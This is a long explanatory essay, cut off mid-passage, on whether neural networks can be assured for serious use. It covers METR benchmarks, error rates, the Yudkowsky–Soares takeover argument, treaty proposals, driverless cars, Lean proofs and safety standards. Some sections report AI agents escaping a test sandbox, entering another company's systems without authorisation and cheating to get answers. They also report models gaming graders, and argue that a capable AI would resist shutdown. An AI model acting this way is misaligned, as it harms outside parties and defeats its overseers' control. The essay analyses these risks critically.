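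In METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

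AI performance may also be improving more slowly on real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly than the trend would predict. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and the records cover only four months at one company. His explanation is plausible, though, because METR's earlier tasks were self-contained and easy to mark, unlike much office work. METR also warned in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI ability varies greatly between types of task.

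None of these horizons can establish that a failure is rare. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. A failure that happens once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of appearing in eight. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview to 99% success gives a horizon of about four minutes, and extending it to 99.9% gives about 16 seconds. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, since Fithian's results show that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks, but they suggest how far 80% success is from the standards engineers set for dangerous equipment. Every failure also scores zero, whether the agent leaves a program unfinished or deletes the customer's files.

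### How much error is too much

Nearly every language model gives some probability to every possible sentence, so it is certain to produce a false one eventually. Kalai and Vempala consider this trivial, because hallucinations will still be rare if the probability of false sentences is small enough. An error rate above zero is no reason to reject a network, but a high enough rate can be. People also misremember birthdays and bluff in examinations, and bugs in hand-written programs have destroyed rockets. Whether 19 missed defects out of 110 is too many depends on how many a human inspector would miss and how serious the consequences would be.

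This reply works well against anyone who demands perfection only from networks, but less well when somebody wants the network to fail. The bank's loan classifier might make fewer mistakes than its staff on ordinary applications, but applicants who have paid for a way to fool it will not send ordinary applications. The classifier's average accuracy is very little help to a bank that needs to know how it performs against those applicants.

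Comparing a network with one person also leaves out second opinions, which the bank or hospital may ask for. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits so that one small network misclassified them, then tested the images on another network with smaller layers. The second network got 20% of them wrong, though stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some adversarial examples were also misclassified by networks trained on entirely different pictures. People share some blind spots too, such as optical illusions, but a hospital that buys a second network to check the first should find out how often the two fail on the same cases.

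How much error is tolerable also depends on what the user does with the answer. In 2023 a judge fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited court cases a language model had invented. The lawyers had believed the cases were real, though anyone could have looked them up. If they had checked every citation before filing, the same rate of invention would only have wasted some of their time.

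## The argument that capable systems may pursue ends nobody chose

Fewer mistakes would not reassure Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), or Nate Soares, its president. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that AI systems much more capable than people would end up killing everyone, because they would be very good at pursuing aims that nobody gave them. An aim in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness. A chess program aims to win because, whatever its opponent does, it keeps finding moves that lead towards a win. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

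1. Training rewards a network for its behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour in training.
2. Nobody can read a trained network's aims or set them reliably.
3. If a system far more capable than people had aims that conflicted with theirs, they could not correct or stop it.
4. Companies are trying to build such a system, and nobody can tell beforehand which round of training will produce it.
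5. Governments must therefore stop the development of more capable AI until somebody knows how to do it safely.

Boiten could accept much of the first two steps, since his case also starts from the fact that nobody designed the inner workings of a trained network. But he fears that a network will fail at its task, while Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a network that successfully pursues some other goal.

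A chatbot that got half its answers wrong would worry Boiten more than it would worry people who fear that capable systems may pursue ends nobody chose. METR's finding that AI systems' time horizons are lengthening counts against Boiten's prediction about reliability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) cites the same research as a sign that AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals. A safeguard that catches an unreliable network's errors may be useless against a system that looks for ways around it.

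### Behaviour and aims

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the network often ran past it to the far right, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Reaching the coin and reaching the far right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two aims.

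Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue from natural selection. It favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped by leading them to energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a network that learned to please people might, once it had more options, pursue something that had only coincided with pleasing them.

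The philosopher Will MacAskill objects to this comparison in a critique listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. He argues that developers have far more control than natural selection did, because they can test a network in situations they have invented and retrain it if they dislike the result. He adds that an AI system's aims could differ from the intended ones without giving it any reason to take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a system with quite alien aims could still be safe if it behaved well in the situations it actually met.

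Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that one chapter of the book "presents effectively zero empirical research". They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the question, but the complaint is fair. The CoinRun result fills part of the gap. It shows that training can leave a network's aim undetermined, but the network in that experiment only learned to go right, so the result doesn't show that the aim will usually be dangerous.

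### Reading and setting aims

Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can give a network a chosen goal by adjusting its weights by hand. Developers instead reward the behaviour they want and hope that the network develops suitable goals as a result. Scher and colleagues note that models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes Amodei's description of training a model with a central document of values and principles that it keeps in mind throughout. This gives developers another way to influence a model's aims, but they still have to find out whether the document has changed the aims or only the behaviour. They can't tell from good behaviour alone, and interpretability methods explain only part of what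 happens inside the model.

Amodei also defends experiments in which researchers get models to misbehave. Critics say the researchers entrap the models by setting up situations in which bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. OpenAI found some traps of this kind in the summer of 2026.

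### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own with software tools, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how agents, without authorisation, got out of this environment and entered parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to the test.

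OpenAI then searched its training records and found earlier cases. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original and submitted a copy, and training rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely. This kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident.

Impossible tasks seem to have made matters worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A less capable model would have failed these tasks and done no harm.

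The incident is good evidence that training can produce an aim nobody chose, in this case getting the answer by any means that works. There is much less evidence of aims that went beyond the task. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to trick the automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to get past human reviewers. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires aims, though not necessarily malicious ones, that would bring a system into conflict with people on a much larger scale. The incident doesn't establish that systems have such aims.

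The incident also supports the engineers who favour safeguards. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later test, models running with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software were in some cases over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The figure is OpenAI's own, from a test designed after the incident, but it suggests that ordinary precautions make a large difference to current models.

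In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The tests found the problem before release, but it was up to OpenAI to act on the results.

### Correcting a system that outperforms people

OpenAI was able to stop the models behind the July incident, but slow to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model responsible for most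 of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would have no chance to correct a far more capable system whose aims were wrong. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so a system that could plan well enough would have a reason to prevent people from doing so, and to behave well until it could. On this view, developers have to get the aims right before they build such a system, because they won't survive a mistake.

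A Lawfare review of the book calls this thesis unproven. It identifies three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI system (give it aims that suit people), whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman one. If capabilities rise gradually, developers may first encounter dangerous aims in systems they can still stop. They might also use those systems to help work out how to align later ones.

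Scher and colleagues accept that this last plan might work, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not solve the problem quickly, and systems that can solve it may already be too dangerous to rely on. They expect the same difficulty with defences in general. People might eventually secure all critical computer networks against AI attacks, for example, but the first systems able to attack them could arrive before that work is finished.

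Barnett and colleagues make a more basic charge in the title of their essay, that nobody could prove the story wrong. If good behaviour in a weak system reveals almost nothing about a strong one, no amount of success with current models would count against Yudkowsky and Soares. The charge is only partly right, because engineers face the same difficulty whenever they make a claim beyond the range they can test, and the claim may still be true. But if Yudkowsky and Soares discount the successes of current models, they can't treat every failure as a sign of coming extinction. The July incident shows that training can go wrong in the way they describe, but it is very weak evidence about whether a later system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

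### What they would forbid

The case for a halt doesn't require Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past cases, so they are much less reliable than the failure rates engineers calculate for aircraft.

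Yudkowsky and Soares's website has an example of the law they want, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as additions and multiplications. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to report it to a new international agency, which could refuse or pause it. Smaller runs would need no permission.

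Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, including ones that nobody could lawfully train again, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. Companies could also adjust an existing model with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, subject to the same reporting rule. The agency's council could permit larger runs, by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. So the treaty would allow many networks that Boiten would keep out of serious work, provided they were far from superintelligence.

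The treaty would also require every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. Each H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second, so a cluster at the limit would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors could not determine what a monitored cluster was doing, its owner would have to turn it off. Continued use of existing models therefore depends on whether inspectors can tell running a model from training one.

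Limits on training would not work for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, too little to require permission. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

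It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues worry that another method might need much less computing power and so escape the limits. These restrictions could cover some of the alternatives to deep learning that other critics recommend, including the hybrid systems that Marcus favours. Marcus would welcome a better route to general intelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares would want governments to control research into it, and perhaps ban it.

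Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions, but the draft permits military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, even in countries that have not signed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI capabilities and some risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They think the halt might last decades. It would also slow job losses, which they treat as a side benefit.

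### Bans and slowdowns

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatures soon passed 1,200. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the technology and institutions as tools for slowing development if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which would only delay superintelligence, or an immediate ban, which would forbid developers to build it.

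The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. The headline's dilemma is that the companies might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Governments have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

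The draft treaty's first footnote advises against smaller steps that merely keep open the option of a later shutdown, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The letter requests something close to those smaller steps. Scher and colleagues are more accommodating and describe a staged plan that begins with transparency and confidence-building. The disagreement is partly about tactics. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Scott Alexander writes that incrementalists expect moderation to keep companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public may respond better to a blunt message.

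In September, Barrett's (2026) *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reported on a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares, whose colleagues want a halt that ends once development is safe. On the same day, Miotti's (2026) *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urged governments to act without waiting for another warning. In October, a group of more than two dozen researchers proposed something in between. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes their plan to stop training new frontier models for perhaps ten years by producing only chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training.

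The companies have so far chosen short delays. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if security has not improved enough by January. Six weeks may be long enough to repair known security faults, but it is a very short time to learn how to read a network's aims. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough for that.

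OpenAI's proposal of the same day looks more like a ban. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want limits on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed that of people, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. But they expect developers to cross the thresholds eventually. Somebody would also have to measure how far a system's intelligence exceeded that of people, and METR already has trouble measuring released models.

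## Whether a technology that cannot be assured must be given up

If training stopped, people would still need to decide where to use the networks they already have. Boiten would keep large networks out of serious applications because nobody can assure these networks. That conclusion also requires that failures do serious harm and that people have a better alternative, which can include doing without.

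### How much evidence a use needs

Suppose a network fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the alternative fails with probability a. A failure costs H with either method, and each use of the network saves b compared with the alternative. On average the network is the better choice if pH, the expected cost of its failures, is less than aH + b. Dividing by H gives

p < a + b/H.

Users rarely know p, but they can replace it with the highest failure rate that the evidence allows.

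If a machine that reads addresses on envelopes saves 5 pence a letter compared with a clerk, and a misdirected letter costs £1, b/H is 0.05. The machine is worth using even if it misreads four more letters in a hundred than the clerk, and a few thousand test letters would be enough to show whether it is that good. A controller for a chemical plant might also save 5 pence per decision, but if a failure costs £10 million, b/H is five in a billion. The owner then needs evidence that the new controller is practically as reliable as the old one.

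The available alternative matters as much as the stakes. A patient with no doctor within reach may gain from a diagnostic network that a teaching hospital would be right to refuse. An average benefit also doesn't show who is harmed. A hiring program may save an employer money while wrongly rejecting some applicants, who have no reason to accept the employer's judgment that the program is worth using.

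### Weather forecasts

Boiten exempts weather forecasting even though lives can depend on it. The exemption makes sense because forecasting errors become apparent within days and an older method is still in use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing regular forecasts from a neural network, AIFS, in February 2025, and kept its physics-based model running alongside it.

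Meteorologists score forecasts against the weather that follows. For rain, a common measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If it rains on seven days out of ten, a forecaster who gave 70% every day scores 0.21, and one who was certain of rain every day scores 0.30. Meteorologists can calculate this without seeing inside AIFS, and if its scores got worse, they could go back to the physics-based model the same day.

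But daily scores mostly measure ordinary weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the European Centre's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading neural networks did. The networks tended to underestimate the records, which by definition exceed anything in the training data for that place. The physics-based model also helps produce the estimate of current conditions that the networks start from. A weather service that gave it up would lose its fallback and one of the network's inputs.

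### Proofs from an untrusted author

Mathematicians can sometimes check an answer completely before they use it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, warned that results without a formal check could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The formal checks use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results had a formal check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

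Errors turned up in OpenAI's manuscripts within a day of their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised another 14.

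The kernel, a small program at the centre of the proof assistant Lean, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. A mathematician can therefore rely on an accepted proof written by a neural network, even though the network itself remains unassured. She still has to read the statement it proves, because a true statement can be worthless. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is divisible by 7, which is true only because there are no such numbers.

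The written proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and released both a paper and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). One lemma in OpenAI's paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code cited for it, so the code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem would still be proved, but a mathematician who learned the method from the paper might learn a mistake.

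Formal checks save experts a great deal of work, which can otherwise be overwhelming. OpenAI had conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about earlier attempts at ten research problems, that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mathematicians can easily do without the unverified manuscripts, because they can treat a problem as open until somebody has checked the proof. They have little choice but to do this with OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI was keeping all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with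 them.

### Driverless taxis

A passenger can't check a driverless taxi's decisions before the car acts on them, so evidence of its safety has to come from its driving record. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a study of 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. They compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human-driven vehicles of the same types, on the same types of road, in the areas where Waymo operated.

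Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections that led to any reported injury (87% to 99%). Kusano and colleagues counted every crash, regardless of who caused it. They have an obvious interest in the result, but they took the crash data from reports that the company must file with the federal regulator, so outsiders can repeat much of the analysis.

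The study is too small to compare deaths. American roads see about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have produced about 0.7 deaths over the distance studied. A fleet twice as deadly would still have had nearly a one in four chance of recording none. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Even a safe fleet can be involved in a death it did not cause. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others.

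The data on serious injuries are still good evidence, and the alternative to a driverless taxi is usually a car with a human driver. Human driving kills about 40,000 Americans a year. On these figures, people who refused to use Waymo's cars until somebody could assure the technology would probably suffer more injuries while they waited. But the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, and the study doesn't show that the taxis are safer than a sober professional in a new car, or than a bus. Another company's network would need its own safety record, and so would Waymo's in a snowy city.

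### Decisions that no later event corrects

A taxi company knows after a crash that something went wrong, but an employer who wrongly rejects an applicant sees nothing that would reveal the mistake.

Suppose a network chooses 100 people from 1,000 applicants, and 80 of them turn out to be good at the job. The employer may think the network is 80% accurate, but the employer's records would look the same whether 90 or 720 of the 900 rejected applicants would have been good at the job. If it was 720, the network did no better than choosing at random. The employer could find out by hiring some of the rejected applicants at random. Few employers would do this, and it would give them an error rate without identifying the other people they had wronged.

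Feedback can also be misleading. The Dutch tax authority chose which childcare benefit claims to inspect more closely using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Inspectors find irregularities only among the people they inspect, so their records will tend to confirm the assumptions built into the model.

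Human interviewers don't learn how rejected applicants would have done either, so the missing feedback is no reason by itself to prefer them to a neural network. A benefits office has a better alternative, because the law states who is entitled to what. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why this helps. The scheme, which didn't use a neural network, wrongly spread people's yearly income evenly over every fortnight and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of them on that basis. Lawyers could follow the method and compare it with the law, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that it was unlawful.

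An opaque network in the same role would have been much harder to challenge. The argument against using a network that can't be assured is therefore strong for benefits decisions, because a mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent, the network's record can't justify relying on it, and officials can apply the written rules instead. In hiring, the alternative is weaker, since informal interviews predict performance poorly. Employers can improve on them by asking every candidate the same questions and scoring the answers, and a rejected candidate can ask to see the scores.

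### What benchmarks can give a regulator

Regulators often hope to get assurance from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that benchmarks can't provide it. In their view, a test supports predictions about untested cases only if a causal theory connects them to the tested ones. For example, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 56 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because Newton's second law, F = ma, implies that the forces will be smaller. Deep learning has no comparable theory connecting a model's behavior on one prompt to its behavior on another.

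They imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In the benchmark, the word "help" appears in every dangerous request and in no safe one. The toy could pass by refusing any request containing that word, then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without using it.

Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark, whatever its size, indicates future behaviour. A large random sample of real requests can bound the failure rate without any causal theory, provided the requests don't change. Crash tests have gaps too. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing only the front corner of cars into a barrier in 2012, just three of the first eleven models did well. A regulator can use Newton's law to relate one speed to another, but not to predict which part of the car will hit the tree. Their argument is much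 stronger against a fixed benchmark, because developers can reuse its test cases in the way Weng objected to.

Stanovsky and colleagues would still allow the use of neural networks. For uses such as medical devices and border control, they would require a person to oversee the network's decisions and answer for them, however well the network scores. For games and spam filters, they would ask only for warning labels like those on cigarettes.

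### Whether a human check helps

Oversight works only if the overseer can still disagree with the network. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 82% of the time. When it was wrong, they gave the right rating about 45% of the time, and the least experienced did so only 20% of the time. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that a human operator may become a "rubber stamp", but they leave the solution to future research.

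A hospital can use a neural network and still have a radiologist read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, two radiologists read each mammogram in one group, as is usual there. In the other group, a network scored each mammogram first. Two radiologists then read those with the highest scores, and one read each of the rest. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

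Some cancers appear between one screening and the next, and these include at least some that the readers missed. Doctors found 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with the network and 1.76 in the other group. The true difference could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more with the network. The network may therefore not have reduced missed cancers, but the trial does show that the new arrangement was not much worse, which may be enough for a hospital short of radiologists. The hospitals could use the network even though nobody had assured it to anything like an aviation standard.

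### Safety standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, defines four safety integrity levels. At the highest, a function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. The 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for correcting faults at the upper three levels. This is weaker than a ban, because engineers may still use it if they justify doing so. The entry also predates the success of deep learning and covers only one use of AI, so it doesn't determine whether a trained network may recognise pedestrians.

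Aviation regulators have been cautious about neural networks but have not refused them altogether. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left guidance on more autonomous systems for later. In its roadmap of the same year, the FAA distinguishes networks that engineers train before approval from those that keep learning in service, and recommends gaining experience first where a failure would matter less.

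The best image classifier cited in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gets 97.0% of the pictures in a standard test right, while safety-critical systems commonly have to keep errors to one in a billion. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the test counts confusing two breeds of dog as an error, and a car's cameras record the same pedestrian many times. Still, the committee is right that better training alone won't close a gap that large.

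The National Academies committee concludes that current networks fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. It wants the rest of the system to compensate. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can take over when a camera-based network fails, and a network that reliably reported its own uncertainty could hand over difficult cases. The committee separately warns that large language models can make false statements and tend to tell users what they want to hear. It described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, and it recommended creating a new engineering discipline for such systems rather than abandoning them.

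### Guards and what they can see

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three strategies for dependable systems: avoiding faults, tolerating them, and managing or recovering from failures. They consider avoiding faults infeasible for neural networks at present and rely mainly on tolerating them, with guards around the network. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality in a similar way.

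The gain can be very large. The probability that an unsafe output gets through is

P(network is wrong) × P(guard misses it, given that the network is wrong).

If the network is wrong once in 1,000 demands and the guard misses one such error in 10,000, an unsafe output gets through once in ten million demands. Engineers can test each rate separately, though they could hardly test the combined rate directly.

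A guard for a car could be a few lines of code that brake whenever something ahead is closer than the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at v metres per second that starts to brake after t seconds, and then slows by d metres per second every second, needs vt + v²/(2d) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², that is about 43 metres. A programmer can prove that this code does what it should, whatever the network outputs.

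But the guard needs information about what is ahead, and without a neural network, lidar can measure the distance to an object but not identify it. A guard that brakes for every object will brake for plastic bags, and the car behind may hit the one braking. To ignore bags, or to brake early for a child about to run into the road, the guard must recognise them, and the only good methods for that are neural networks. The guard then needs the same assurance that the first network lacked. It may also fail at the same time as the first network. If a tenth of that network's errors come from glare that also makes the guard fail, an unsafe output gets through at least once in 10,000 demands, a thousand times the earlier figure.

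Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. They propose giving such guards different sensors or methods from the main network, putting simpler guards around them, and dividing the operating conditions into narrow classes. They also recommend giving the system a safe way to fail, as when a faulty train stops. Failing safely on a road is harder than it sounds. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software misjudged the collision, and the taxi then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

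A guard is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with a Lean proof. Nobody can build a simple guard for a network that looks for tumours, because a simple program that could recognise the network's mistakes could also do most of its work.

### Interpretable models and hybrids

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence that people should replace opaque models used for high-stakes decisions, rather than adding safeguards to them, where a model that people can read does as well. She believes readable models often do as well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record. She has little faith in programs that explain an opaque model afterwards, because an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and one that always matched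 would make the model unnecessary.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a rule short enough to memorise was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rule predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. A defendant can point out that the court has his age wrong, or ask why being a young man should count against him.

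Rudin's argument supplies the premise that a better alternative exists, so it is strongest where she can produce one. The Florida rule still lacks feedback on jailed defendants, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released. For speech and photographs, nobody has found a short rule that works. Rudin has helped to develop image classifiers that justify a decision by showing similar parts of earlier pictures, but trained weights still determine what counts as similar.

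Hybrid systems divide the work between a network and explicit reasoning. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from mathematical Olympiads. Its network generated extra points and lines to draw, and a conventional program worked out what followed from them. An unhelpful addition wasted time but couldn't produce a false proof. Hybrids are less reassuring when the network supplies the facts. Engineers could give a driverless car provably correct rules about when to stop, but if the network labels a child as a plastic bag, the car will apply the rule for plastic bags.

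### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the most ambitious alternative in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system's behaviour meets the specification in that model. The network could stay opaque, because the proof would be about its behaviour.

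Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative, and the difficulty of modeling the world is a good reason to agree. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the model would have to predict what patients will do with the advice and how their bodies will respond. If the model leaves out a drug interaction, the verifier could approve advice that poisons someone, even if the proof contains no errors. Such proposals are more promising for a power grid controller, because engineers already have good equations for most of what can happen in a grid.

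## What the Luddites wanted and what technophobia is

People who refuse to trust neural networks are likely to be called Luddites or technophobes. The original Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, mostly to defend their wages and their trades. Technophobia is a fear or dislike of technology that doesn't depend on evidence about the particular device, so the term poorly describes what the Luddites did.

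### Three trades and their machines

Luddism began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames, mostly in villages. Few owned a frame, and most paid weekly rent for one whether or not they had work. By 1811 the war with Napoleon had damaged trade, and bad harvests had raised food prices.

In *Engines of Mischief*, Randall (2006) identifies three connected grievances. The hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, were cutting the rate they paid for each piece. Outsiders had bought frames to rent out, which brought more workers into the trade. Some hosiers were using wide frames to make cheap stockings called cut-ups, which women and apprentices could knit with little training.

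The first protests did no lasting damage. Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold disabled frames making cut-ups by removing the jack-wires. According to Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in churches as "hostages" and demanded fair prices, properly apprenticed workers and wages in cash instead of goods. They got no agreement. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd went to Arnold and smashed 50 frames by Randall's count, or 60 by Griffin's.

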